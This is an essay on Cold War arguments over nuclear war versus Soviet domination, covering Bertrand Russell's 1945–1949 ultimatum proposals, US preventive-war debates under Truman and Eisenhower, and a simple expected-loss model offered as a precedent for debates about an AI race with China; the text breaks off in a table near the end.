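# Nuclear Catastrophe or Soviet Domination: The Cold War Debates as a Precedent for AI

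## The two dangers and how the choice was posed

Between the end of the Second World War in 1945 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, people in Western Europe and North America feared that the Soviet Union, a communist dictatorship whose armies had occupied Eastern Europe, would extend its rule to the rest of the continent and perhaps much further. They also feared a nuclear war that would kill many millions of people. Arming heavily and refusing concessions seemed to make Soviet expansion less likely but nuclear war more likely, while making concessions or disarming seemed to do the reverse. Philosophers, strategists and officials argued for two decades over how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other. People who now dispute whether the United States should race China to advanced artificial intelligence use that argument as a precedent.

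### What people feared

The fear of Soviet domination began with events in Eastern Europe. At the Yalta conference of 1945, the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, promised that the countries in his sphere would have democratic governments, but he then set up police dictatorships in them. Even the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, a severe critic of Western policy, wrote in *Has Man a Future* (1961) that Stalin had done everything in his power to make conciliation impossible. American planners did not think they could keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe either. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes the emergency war plan that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in December 1949. Its drafters assumed that Soviet forces would attack in Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, that atomic bombing would not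 stop them, and that the Western allies would have to retreat to Britain and North Africa and fight their way back, much as they had after 1942. According to Stephen Hayhurst, Russell thought in 1948 that a Soviet conquest of Western Europe was a strong possibility.

Conquest was only one form of the danger. In his *Address to American Society of Newspaper Editors* (1961), President John F. Kennedy described nuclear arms as a shield behind which subversion and infiltration advanced, taking weak countries one at a time. "Domination" could therefore mean limits on a country's foreign policy, a satellite government that took orders from Moscow, or Soviet rule over the whole world. Which of these a writer meant matters a great deal, because the worst was also the least likely.

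The meaning of "catastrophe" varied just as much. In his 1953 inaugural address, President Dwight Eisenhower spoke of a power to erase human life from the planet. A year later the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, wrote to him that four or five hydrogen bombs would obliterate London and several million people. That same week the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization. Holloway quotes all three as evidence that leaders on both sides had grasped how bad a nuclear war would be. They had, but they were describing different events. Extinction is a far larger loss than the destruction of a capital city, and an argument that holds for one may fail for the other. Russell admitted that nobody knew which outcome to expect. He wrote that a nuclear war might end the species, leave scattered bands of plunderers, or at the very best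 produce harsh governments that rationed every necessity.

### The weapons, 1945 to 1962

The size of the second danger changed quickly. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite thermonuclear fuel, and its yield is measured in megatons, or millions of tons of TNT. Holloway dates the main steps as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States drops two atomic bombs on Japan. No other country has the weapon. |
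| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, several years before the CIA thought probable. |
| November 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen device of 10 megatons. |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb. |
| Spring 1954 | The United States tests a 15-megaton device, more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. |
| November 1955 | A Soviet test shows mastery of the full hydrogen bomb design. |
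| October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches the satellite Sputnik, which shows that its rockets can carry a warhead between continents. |
| 1962 | The United States has 203 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 36. |

In its first years the bomb did not seem able to end a world war by itself. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs concluded that the Soviet Union could lose seventy cities to atomic bombs and still fight on. Holloway infers from fragmentary evidence that Soviet planners also expected their country to survive such an attack undefeated. By 1960 both general staffs expected a war to open with a full-scale nuclear attack on the other side's missiles, bombers, government centers and industry. The American stockpile grew from 369 weapons in 1950 to more than 27,000 in 1962, and the Soviet stockpile grew from a handful to about 3,300. The United States kept a large lead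 throughout, but neither side believed it could strike first and escape retaliation.

In 1946, risking war with the Soviet Union meant risking a war in which only the United States had atomic bombs. By 1961 both sides had thousands of nuclear weapons, so someone could have changed his mind about taking that risk without changing his view of communism.

### The policies in dispute

A *preventive war* is a war a country starts now because it expects its rival to be more dangerous later. A *pre-emptive war* answers an attack the country thinks is imminent. The first calls for a forecast of the rival's future strength, and the second for a warning that the rival's forces are about to move. Such a warning was hard to get. Holloway explains that a government that waited for certainty might "go late" and lose much of its force on the ground, while one that acted on a doubtful signal might "go early"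 and start a war nobody had intended.

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. It became the organizing principle of American policy in 1953, when Eisenhower, who wanted to limit military spending, chose to rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation against any large Soviet aggression. His critics replied that the threat would be believable only in the most extreme case, and that a small aggression would force the United States to choose between doing nothing and starting a general war. The hardest case was West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside communist East Germany. Soviet conventional forces around the city were overwhelming, and from November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to end the Western powers' rights there. The Western alliance might have had to use nuclear weapons first to defend the city, and take nuclear strikes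 in return.

*Unilateral disarmament* means giving up one's nuclear weapons without requiring the rival to do the same. Readers of the period's polemics can easily confuse it with disarmament by treaty, which binds both sides, or with neutrality, which Russell supported for Britain in 1961. He wanted Britain to leave NATO, the Western military alliance, and join a bloc of neutral states that could mediate between East and West.

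### The slogans

Most people encountered the choice between these policies as a rhyming slogan. *‘better red than dead’* (Word Histories, 2018) traces "better dead than red" to July 1930, long before the atomic bomb existed. John Edgerton, president of the US National Association of Manufacturers, had boasted that morning prayers in his factory raised output and that he screened job applicants for dangerous ideas. In response, the left-wing magazine *The Nation* sarcastically proposed the phrase as an epitaph for workers who starved in the Depression.

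Some writers trace the English phrase to a German one, *lieber tot als rot*, which they credit to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has found no evidence that the German form is older. A similar slogan did exist by 1938, when Nazi demonstrators in the Austrian city of Graz chanted "better dead than red-white-red", but it referred to the colors of the Austrian flag and opposed Austrian independence.

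Both slogans took on their nuclear meaning in West Germany in 1958. The government of Konrad Adenauer, a Christian Democrat, had decided to accept tactical atomic weapons for the West German forces, and the state election in North Rhine-Westphalia on 6 July became a test of that decision. A leaflet from Essen, now in the Deutsches Bergbau-Museum Bochum, urged voters to decide against *Atomtod*, "atomic death". Adenauer's party won a small majority. The next day an Ohio newspaper, the *Akron Beacon Journal*, reported that the socialists had campaigned along lines "sometimes described as 'better Red than dead.'" This is the earliest political use that Word Histories has found. Two days before that report, the advice column Dear Abby had used the phrase as the title of a letter about lipstick on a parakeet, so it may already have been familiar.

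The opposite slogan appeared in the same campaign. A speaker at the 1958 congress of the SED, the ruling party of communist East Germany, called *lieber tot als rot* the Christian Democrats' election slogan and joked that someone had invented it in the bishop's palace at Essen. He also called it dishonest because, he said, nobody in the Ruhr had put socialism on the agenda; people were asking only for the removal of rocket bases and for a zone free of atomic weapons. He was not a neutral witness, since his party had strong reasons to play down what Soviet power meant for Germans, but his remark shows that the German phrase was in circulation by then.

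Many people thought Russell had coined "better red than dead", but he credited it to "West German friends of peace". The place and date fit that attribution, though it is less certain that the peace campaigners coined the phrase, because the Akron report uses it to describe their position and does not quote them. People still associated it with Russell, who had written in 1958 that he would choose communist domination over human extinction if no other alternative remained. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* described the popular image of him in the early 1960s as "'better red than dead' Bertie". Americans were already using the reverse slogan, "better dead than red", by then. In September 1959 a woman declared it at a Chicago rally against Khrushchev's visit to the United States.

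During the Berlin crisis, *Time* reported, Gallup asked people in Britain whether they would rather be Red than dead. Thirty-one percent chose Red, 21 percent chose nuclear war, and 48 percent would not answer. *Time* called the question loaded. Opinion was much clearer when the same poll asked about a decision a government might actually face. Only one person in eight thought Berlin worth a nuclear war, and 81 percent put their faith in a summit meeting.

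Kennedy attacked the slogans from the political center in his *Address at University of Washington* (1961). In the passage reprinted in the blogger nomadicjoe's *Kennedy Revisited -2* (2008), he complained that extremists of both kinds saw only two choices, "to be either Red or dead", and argued that a country needed both arms and negotiation because either alone would fail. Russell reached a similar view from the other side of the argument. He wrote that neither government would ever adopt the slogan that meant its own submission, and that since neither could win a war, the only settlement open to them was one that preserved the existing balance.

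### Weighing the two dangers

Kennedy and Russell objected that the slogans left out the middle course. The slogans also left out probabilities. Western governments could choose only between policies, each of which carried some chance of both war and Soviet rule.

Suppose there are two policies, firmness and yielding, and that firmness brings a higher chance of war and a lower chance of domination. Let W stand for how bad a war would be and D for how bad domination would be. The expected loss from a policy is its chance of war times W, plus its chance of domination times D. Firmness has the smaller expected loss only if

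(added chance of war) × W < (reduction in the chance of domination) × D.

Dividing both sides by D and by the added chance of war gives

W ÷ D < (reduction in the chance of domination) ÷ (added chance of war).

The right-hand side is the *break-even ratio*, which is how many times worse than domination a war must be before yielding becomes the better policy. An example with invented numbers shows how it works.

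| Policy | Chance of war | Chance of domination |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | 10% | 5% |
| Yielding | 2% | 45% |

Firmness raises the chance of war by 8 percentage points and lowers the chance of domination by 40. Since 40 is five times 8, firmness is the better choice only if war is less than five times as bad as domination. If domination counts as a loss of 1 and war as a loss of 3, firmness has an expected loss of 0.35 and yielding has one of 0.51, so firmness is better. If war counts as a loss of 10, the expected losses are 1.05 and 0.65, so yielding is better.

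Someone who expected war to end the human species might consider it a thousand times as bad. For the same 40-point gain, firmness would then be justified only if it added no more than 0.04 percentage points to the chance of war, for example by raising it from 2 percent to 2.04 percent. Russell gave a reason for setting W very high: past tyrannies had eventually been reformed or swept away, and improvement stays possible as long as people exist. He also counted the great numbers of people in neutral India and Africa whom a war would kill, though they had no part in the quarrel. A Western voter who thought only of his own country would leave them out of W.

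The slogans reduce this comparison to the case where every probability is zero or one. If firmness means certain death and yielding means certain Soviet rule, the break-even ratio is one, and the only question is which outcome is worse. When the probabilities lie in between, the answer to that question does not settle the policy. A person who thinks war is three times as bad as Soviet rule would rather be red than dead, but on the invented figures above should still support firmness. Conversely, if firmness added 20 percentage points to the chance of war and removed only 10 from the chance of domination, the ratio would be one half, and even someone who thought war slightly less bad than Soviet domination should yield.

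The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody could measure. If firmness in the example adds 4 points of war risk instead of 8, the break-even ratio doubles to ten. The period matters as well. Russell argued that an accidental war was not very probable in any given month but was almost certain over the years that governments expected the Cold War to last. A hypothetical steady risk of 1 percent a year comes to about 39 percent over fifty years. His conclusion requires the risk to stay roughly constant, and governments could hope to reduce it. Even so, comparing one year's risk of war with a lifetime's risk of domination makes firmness look much safer than it is.

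The comparison also assumes that firmness raises the chance of war, which Eisenhower denied. In a television broadcast in March 1959, he said that global conflict could destroy civilization, that the Soviet leaders knew this, and that the best way to reduce the risk of war was to stand firm over Berlin. If he was right, firmness lowered both dangers and was the better policy however bad a war would be. Khrushchev did drop his deadline, as we would expect if Eisenhower was right. But one peaceful outcome is weak evidence, because a crisis with a 20 percent risk of war is nearly as likely to end peacefully as one with a 1 percent risk.

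## Bertrand Russell's ultimatum proposal, 1945 to 1950

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. Russell thought the West should use that advantage, while it lasted, to make a two-sided nuclear war impossible. He wanted the countries that favored international control of atomic energy to form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined them and admitted inspectors. He was then willing to risk a war to avoid Soviet rule. He reversed his position only after the hydrogen bomb was developed, and the public later associated him with the slogan "better red than dead."

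From 1946, Russell's terms were those of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the United Nations. As the philosopher David Blitz explains in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (2000), the plan would have given an international agency control of uranium and its uses, with inspection and no veto for any government. The Soviet Union refused because its leaders saw the plan as an American way to undermine their sovereignty.

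How we judge Russell's proposal depends partly on what he expected the Soviet leaders to do. The philosopher Ray Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), distinguishes three positions. *Unconditional preventive war* means attacking now or soon, whatever the rival does. An *ultimatum expected to succeed* threatens war unless the rival accepts stated terms, and its advocate believes the rival will accept. An *ultimatum expected to fail* makes the same threat to a rival who will probably refuse. Both ultimatums are forms of conditional preventive war. Perkins holds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly recommended an ultimatum he expected to succeed, that he recommended one he expected to fail only in a single private letter, and that he never recommended an unconditional attack.

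### What Russell said

Russell was writing an article about the bomb three days after Hiroshima when he learned of the attack on Nagasaki. In *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) he called for an international authority with the sole power to make such weapons, but he doubted that either the United States or the Soviet Union would agree to it. He then described a course he thought "less Utopian and less desirable", in which the United States could insist on disarmament everywhere except at home and among its close allies. He expected any wars this required to be brief, but feared that respect for international justice would stop Washington from trying it.

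On 1 September Russell told his friend Gamel Brenan that only an American war on Russia within two years, followed by a world empire, could save the world. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" it. Perkins cites the letter as a clear rejection of unconditional preventive war. It is, but it also shows that Russell already believed such a war would work.

In "Humanity's Last Chance", published on 20 October 1945, Russell proposed a world confederation and an ultimatum to the Soviet Union. If it still refused to join after time for reflection, he wrote, war would be justified, and a *casus belli*, a ground for declaring war, "would not be difficult to find". His conditions were that peaceful persuasion had failed, that the war could be won without exhausting the victors, that the world government would be democratic, and that the aim was a system in which wars were less likely.

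Russell put the threat most bluntly in a speech to the Royal Empire Society on 3 December 1947. He said the Western alliance should be strong enough to tell Russia that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think that Russia would give way. Nine days earlier, however, he had written to Albert Einstein that frightening Russia was the only hope of peace, and a slender one.

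In February 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. In a March article Russell still recommended the threat but gave no opinion on whether it would work. In May he replied to a paper by Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, that proposed compulsory inspection of the Soviet Union. Russell pointed out that this would legally be an act of war. In the reply, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, he said he did not think the Russians would yield without a war, though he hoped he was wrong. He predicted that in such a war Soviet troops would overrun Western Europe, that most of its educated people would die in labor camps, and that the region would be "lost to civilization for centuries". "Even at such a price," he wrote, "I think war would be worth while." He was not asking for war at once. Military strategists had told him that the West would be stronger in a few years and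 that Russia would still have no atomic bomb.

The statement that attracted most attention came on 20 November 1948, at Westminster School in London, while Soviet forces were blockading West Berlin. In the talk itself Russell recommended strengthening the Western alliance in the hope that the Russians would see they could not win a war. A questioner then asked about Britain's chances of surviving another one. If "the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", Russell answered, there were three alternatives:

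- war before Russia had atomic bombs, ending fairly swiftly in a Western victory;
- war after Russia had them, ending in a Western victory after frightful carnage;
- submission, which would mean inviting the Russians to come in and set up their concentration camps.

He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the two wars was clear to him. Newspapers reported that he had called for an atomic war. Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the school who later became British chancellor of the exchequer, remembered it the same way decades afterwards. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, objects that Lawson had forgotten the "if", which Russell thought important enough to italicise when he corrected the typescript. Lawson answered that Russell expected the condition to be met. There is good evidence for this. Russell had written in April that he did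 not believe anyone could persuade the Russians they would lose, and that he therefore expected a war.

Russell returned to the threat on 3 September 1949, when he wrote that the West should insist on international control "even to the point of war, if necessary". The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb five days earlier, but the West did not yet know.

### Four premises

Russell's 1947 pamphlet *Towards World Government* set out his reasoning in ten numbered propositions, which he compared to a mathematical demonstration. Together with his answer at Westminster School, they amount to four claims: a later war would be far worse than an early one, submission was unthinkable, the West could win a short war at that time, and world government would follow.

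**A later war would be far worse.** Russell was right about the weapons, as the hydrogen bomb showed within a few years. But the argument also needs a high chance that the later war would happen. Let *p* be that chance if the West waits, let *k* be how many times worse the later war would be, and let *q* be the chance that the Soviet Union refuses the ultimatum and war follows. Suppose also that the ultimatum removes the later danger, whether the Soviet Union accepts it or loses the war. Leaving Soviet domination aside, the ultimatum has the smaller expected loss only if

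*q* < *p* × *k*.

Russell wrote in 1947 that if diplomatic pressure failed, war was inevitable "sooner or later", so *p* equals one. If the later war would be ten times as bad as an immediate one, the ultimatum is the better policy even if the Soviets are certain to refuse. This explains why his growing pessimism about the Soviet response did not by itself turn him against war. If *p* is only 5 percent, however, the ultimatum becomes the worse policy once the chance of refusal passes 50 percent.

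Russell based his high value for *p* on a forecast. In an Amsterdam lecture, reported in the Otago Daily Times' *Russo-American War Would Bring the End of Western Europe* (1947), he predicted that once Russia had a store of atomic bombs, it would make demands in China, Persia and Greece that America would risk war to resist. In 1950 a cabled report from Sydney quoted him as saying that a third world war was already in its early stages and would last about ten years. The Spectator (1950) suspected that the cable had distorted his meaning, but judged the forecast worth about as much as one from the comedian Danny Kaye. A few years later Russell put the chance of war at six to four.

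In October 1945 Russell wrote that he would prefer the chaos of atomic war to universal domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. The Soviet purges of Polish intellectuals gave him reason to fear Soviet rule. But in April 1948 he ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as follows: a peaceful division of the world, an early war ending in American victory, a Russian victory, and an inconclusive war. So even at his most anti-Soviet, he thought Soviet rule over the whole world was less bad than an inconclusive war that would lead to another.

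Douglas Lackey, in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (1984), calls the choice between a one-sided nuclear war and worldwide Soviet domination a false dilemma, because coexistence behind a strong defense was also possible. Russell had considered this option in his October 1945 article, which included a fallback plan for the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly and protect any country that joined its alliance and made no bombs of its own, an arrangement much like NATO. By 1948 he thought coexistence was the best outcome but an unlikely one, because he believed the Soviet leaders were insincere when they spoke of it.

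The American diplomat George Kennan was more hopeful. He argued in 1947 that the Soviet leaders were in no hurry, because their ideology led them to expect eventual victory, so the West could contain them patiently. He also warned that open threats might leave them unable to back down without losing prestige. This objection applies directly to an ultimatum, and Blitz faults Russell for never answering it.

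Russell's own letter of May 1948 contradicts the claim that the West could win a short war. He reported that, according to "the best experts", neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop Russia from reaching the Straits of Dover, and he expected Russia to destroy every big town in England without using an atomic bomb. He had no doubt that America would win in the end, but he was describing a long war fought over a ruined continent. Six months later, however, he told a skeptical questioner at Westminster School that people who knew had assured him atomic bombs would defeat the Russian war effort very quickly.

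The American arsenal could not have done that. Lackey reports that it grew from two bombs in 1945 to thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948, and that American bombers could not reliably deliver them. He concludes that an attack would have massacred Russian civilians and brought the Soviet army into Western Europe, and he suspects that the ultimatum alone might have provoked that invasion. Russell could not have known these figures, which were among the best-kept secrets of the period, but he knew that he was relying on other people's assurances and that those assurances conflicted. A long and destructive early war also makes *k* smaller, which weakens the case for fighting early.

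**World government would follow.** This claim had some historical support, since states had created both the League of Nations and the United Nations after world wars. But Russell had called his confederation Utopian in 1945, because the United States would have to give up its absolute sovereignty. A victorious United States with no rival left would have had even less reason to do so.

Einstein raised a related doubt in November 1947, in comments on an article by Russell. Blitz reconstructs these comments from Einstein's marked copy of the article. Einstein noted that the Baruch Plan bound Russia immediately but let the United States decide when to hand over its own bombs. He would have invited the Russians into a world government and, if they declined, started one without them while still aiming to bring them in. Russell rejected any attempt to conciliate Russia as wishful thinking.

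It is also unclear how much freedom Russia would have kept. Perkins says it would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have remained socialist. But Russell's own statements describe what would have been a form of domination for Russians. He wrote in the Marseille letter that "Communism must be wiped out". He said at Westminster School that the Western alliance must impose itself on the world, and he thought the Russians could be completely re-educated within about thirty years.

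### Whether this was advocacy of preventive war

Lackey describes Russell's October 1945 article as "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". The ultimatum demanded that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty, and he thinks a condition so hard to accept makes the proposal almost the same as an unconditional call for war. In *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* (1996), he argues that a man who resolves to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress is wicked, however unlikely he thinks the meeting is. Utilitarians judge by the real chance of harm, and Russell had very little evidence about how Stalin would react. The threat would have worked only if Stalin believed it. That probably required the United States to commit itself publicly to carrying it out, so the plan involved either a useless bluff or a commitment to mass killing.

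Blitz denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war in any form, and says he proposed a "conditional threat of war" whose purpose was to prevent war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, whereas a prosecutor who asks the court for that penalty wants the execution itself. Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, replies that this description makes the policy sound too mild, because if the Soviet Union had defied the threat, the next step would have been war. Blitz, in *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, answers that a government can reconsider before it carries out a threat, and that Russell always ranked a peaceful settlement first. Blitz grants that Russell exaggerated the Soviet menace.

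Russell's words support Perkins. In a 1959 television interview, John Freeman asked whether he would have used atomic weapons on the Russians if they had refused. "I should," Russell said, explaining that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." His preference for a peaceful settlement doesn't resolve the question either, since most people who recommend a preventive war would be glad to get what they want without fighting.

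Perkins and Lackey are partly answering different questions. Perkins is mainly concerned with how much Russell was to blame, and someone who sincerely expects his threat to succeed is less to blame than someone who expects a war. Lackey's point about real probabilities concerns the policy, which would have been just as dangerous whether or not Russell was sincere. The defense of Russell's sincerity is also weaker than it looks for December 1947, given what he had just told Einstein.

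### Denials and admissions

Russell spent years disputing what he had said. Eight days after the Westminster School talk, he wrote to *The Observer* to deny that he had urged immediate war. In his Nobel lecture of December 1950, he joked that cities should keep pools of mechanical sharks for people who craved excitement and that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day with them. In 1951 he admitted that he had once hoped threats might induce the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Perkins finds these denials accurate if "preventive war" means an unconditional attack.

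In 1954 Marseille published the letter. Russell then began saying he had completely forgotten favoring a policy of threats. In his autobiography of 1969 he mentioned only the letter and the school talk, dated the whole episode to 1948, and said he had thought Russia very likely to yield. In fact he had made the proposal in print since 1945, and the letter predicted that the Russians would not yield. Blitz thinks critics wore him down, and that after the hydrogen bomb the difference between threatening war and starting one no longer mattered to him. Perkins suspects that Russell confessed to the milder policy to draw attention away from the harsher one in the letter. Neither can prove a motive, but Russell's claim to have forgotten is hard to believe, because his 1953 denial referred readers to his 1951 letter, which contained the admission.

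## Preventive war in American government, 1950 to 1954

Nobody in Washington had to act on Russell's ultimatum, but in the same years American officers and officials were asking whether the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it grew more dangerous. Presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower both decided against an attack, though Eisenhower raised the question himself in 1953.

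The case for attacking had four premises:

- War with the Soviet Union is likely sooner or later.
- The American position is getting worse.
- Victory now would come at a tolerable price.
- Nothing short of war will remove the danger.

The inequality for Russell's ultimatum applies here with the same simplifying assumptions, except that a preventive war gives the rival no chance to accept terms, so *q*, the chance of an immediate war, becomes one. With *p* as the chance of a later war and *k* as how many times worse it would be, attacking now has the smaller expected loss only if

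1 < *p* × *k*.

The chance of the later war has to exceed 10 percent if that war would be ten times as bad as an early one, and 50 percent if it would be only twice as bad. An early war that dragged on for years would lower *k*, and any policy that made the later war less likely would lower *p*.

### Striking first as a form of defense

The idea of preventive war came from the theory of air power. Adherents of the theory believed that no defense could stop every bomber, so the surest protection was to destroy the enemy's aircraft and bases first. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the army historian Gentile (2000) traces this reasoning through the early American war plans and finds that the planners cared more about winning a war than about deterring one.

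General Orvil Anderson took the reasoning furthest. As main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, he argued there that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". By this reasoning, destroying that force before the enemy could use it was defense rather than aggression. This removes the difference between preventive and pre-emptive war, because a judgment about what the Soviet Union was building its bombers for could justify an attack without any warning that they were about to take off.

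In December 1947 the official board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini came close to the same position. The board, headed by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defense, and that the United States must be prepared to take them before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the paragraphs on striking first when they sent the report to Truman, and noted that such a change in policy was a political decision for him to make. The secretary of defense, James Forrestal, explained that the change would require a law redefining aggression and making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile thinks Forrestal chose the word "retaliation" to avoid endorsing preventive war outright.

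Truman did not adopt the change. The board's wording was ambiguous, because it could cover both a strike on bombers about to take off and a war against a rival that might attack in five years.

### NSC 68 and the public advocates

On 31 January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered a review of American objectives in light of the Soviet bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the drafting of the resulting top-secret paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). *NSC 68* is best known for recommending a rapid military build-up, which it compared with three other courses: existing policies, isolation and war.

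The drafters took the case for war seriously. They wrote that its supporters believed the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its armies only because it was expedient. Some supporters also doubted that democracies could mobilize their resources without a war. The drafters conceded that history gave this last argument force, but they still rejected war, partly on military grounds. The United States could attack only with atomic weapons, which the drafters did not expect to make the Kremlin surrender. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia, and the long struggle that followed would destroy free institutions in Western Europe.

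The drafters' other reasons for rejecting preventive war were moral and political. A surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, who would doubt that the war was just and that their government had honestly tried for a settlement. Even more people abroad would share these doubts, making it hard for the victors to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. This objection bears on Russell's hope that world government would follow an American victory. The National Security Council paper did allow pre-emptive war, in which the United States would strike first if a Soviet blow was on its way or about to fall.

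In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews publicly argued for preventive war. He said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for a peaceful world, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." The government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards, Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, removed him from his post.

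Anderson had been giving similar lectures since 1947. He lost his command because he expressed these views to the public, which Gentile says frightened Americans and openly challenged the official policy of containing the Soviet Union. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson that the incident had put his view before the nation more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible.

Truman wrote in his memoirs that many in the military had favored preventive war and that the idea was foolish: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile suspects that Truman was writing partly with hindsight, describing the late 1940s in terms of deterrence, a policy that took hold only after 1950.

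### Eisenhower's question

Eisenhower considered preventive war soon after he took office. In the summer of 1953 he had three teams of officials argue for rival strategies in an exercise known as Project Solarium. One team advocated rolling back communist control even at a substantial risk of general war. As he listened, Eisenhower wrote, "Global war as a defense of freedom. Almost contradiction in terms."

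On 8 September Eisenhower sent a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who wanted a spectacular effort to relax world tensions. Eisenhower argued that because Soviet leaders knew how destructive the new weapons were and still refused to make an honest effort at international control, Americans had to assume they were considering using the weapons aggressively. The United States would therefore have to be ready at every moment to inflict greater losses than the Soviets could inflict on it. He thought this would deter an attack, but that if the contest went on indefinitely, its cost would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. Americans would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate."

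In the passage, Eisenhower asks a question that depends on a series of conditions, and does not make a recommendation. Two of the conditions are weak. Soviet leaders had refused the Baruch Plan because they thought it would undermine their sovereignty, which is a different motive from planning an attack. Eisenhower was also reducing the cost of readiness at the time by relying on nuclear weapons instead of large armies. He gave no figure for the point at which a military budget turns a democracy into a dictatorship.

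Within days, Eisenhower had a more conciliatory idea, which became his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy* describes another memorandum, of 31 December, in which he worried that nuclear weapons favored a nation willing to launch a surprise attack. He asked for a meeting of his senior advisers to study the problem, though a supporter of preventive war could have used the same worry as a reason to strike first.

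Eisenhower rejected preventive war even though, as Ira Chernus quotes him in the History News Network's *The Real Eisenhower*, "he would rather be atomized than communized". He could hold that view and still refuse to start a war because he did not think those were the only two outcomes open to him.

### The 1954 proposal and the formal rejection

Preventive war was proposed again in the spring of 1954. According to the historian David Rosenberg, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately precipitating war with the Soviet Union soon, before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the nation's founding principles.

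That December the planning board of the National Security Council (1954) circulated NSC 5440, a draft statement of basic policy. NSC 5440 rejected preventive war for both the United States and its allies, and also ruled out "acts intended to provoke war." The second prohibition covered the study group's approach, since a government can bring on a war without firing first. In January 1955 the council adopted the final version, NSC 5501, which also rejected preventive war. A council report from the end of the decade still described preventive war as unacceptable to the United States and its major allies.

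The planners also discussed provocation in a passage they bracketed, as they usually did with wording still in dispute. Provocative acts might lose the government the public support it would need if it had to use force. And if the Soviet leaders concluded that the United States was bent on war, they might feel they had to start one themselves. In terms of the inequality, talk of preventive war raises *p*, the risk that its advocates wanted to remove.

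### How likely a later war seemed

Some officials thought war was coming. In early 1950, Nitze judged the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous fall, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

Few of his senior colleagues, however, expected a deliberate Soviet attack. The chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet conduct under the American monopoly, reports that they worried more about accident and miscalculation. The planners of 1954 also thought a deliberate Soviet attack unlikely in the next five years, provided the West stayed strong. Even once the Soviet Union could cripple the United States, they did not expect it to start a general war unless it believed it could first destroy or neutralize America's ability to retaliate.

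Soviet conduct gave them some grounds for this. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan in 1945 and dropped the request when Truman refused. In 1946 he withdrew his troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948 but accepted defeat when the Western powers supplied the city by air, although his army could have taken it. An advocate of preventive war could fairly reply that Stalin had been cautious because only the Americans had the bomb. The chapter itself attributes his restraint partly to the American monopoly, so his conduct before 1949 is weaker evidence of what a Soviet Union with atomic weapons would do.

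Miscalculation is harder to dismiss because it could start a war that neither side wanted. But it supports a preventive war only if the chance of a later war is high. If *k* is ten, a 20 percent chance is high enough to justify an attack, but a 5 percent chance is not. Officials had no way to measure the chance, and neither figure would have looked absurd in 1954.

### The shrinking lead

The forecast that the American position would get worse was correct. NSC 68 predicted that by mid-1954 the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs and be able to do serious damage to the United States. In December 1954 the National Security Council planners wrote that the Soviet Union could already do so, and that over the next five years it would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow. They expected Soviet intercontinental missiles by about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and knew of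 no defense against them.

What the lead had been worth is another matter. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* gives these estimates of the American arsenal during the monopoly:

| Year | Nuclear weapons | Total yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
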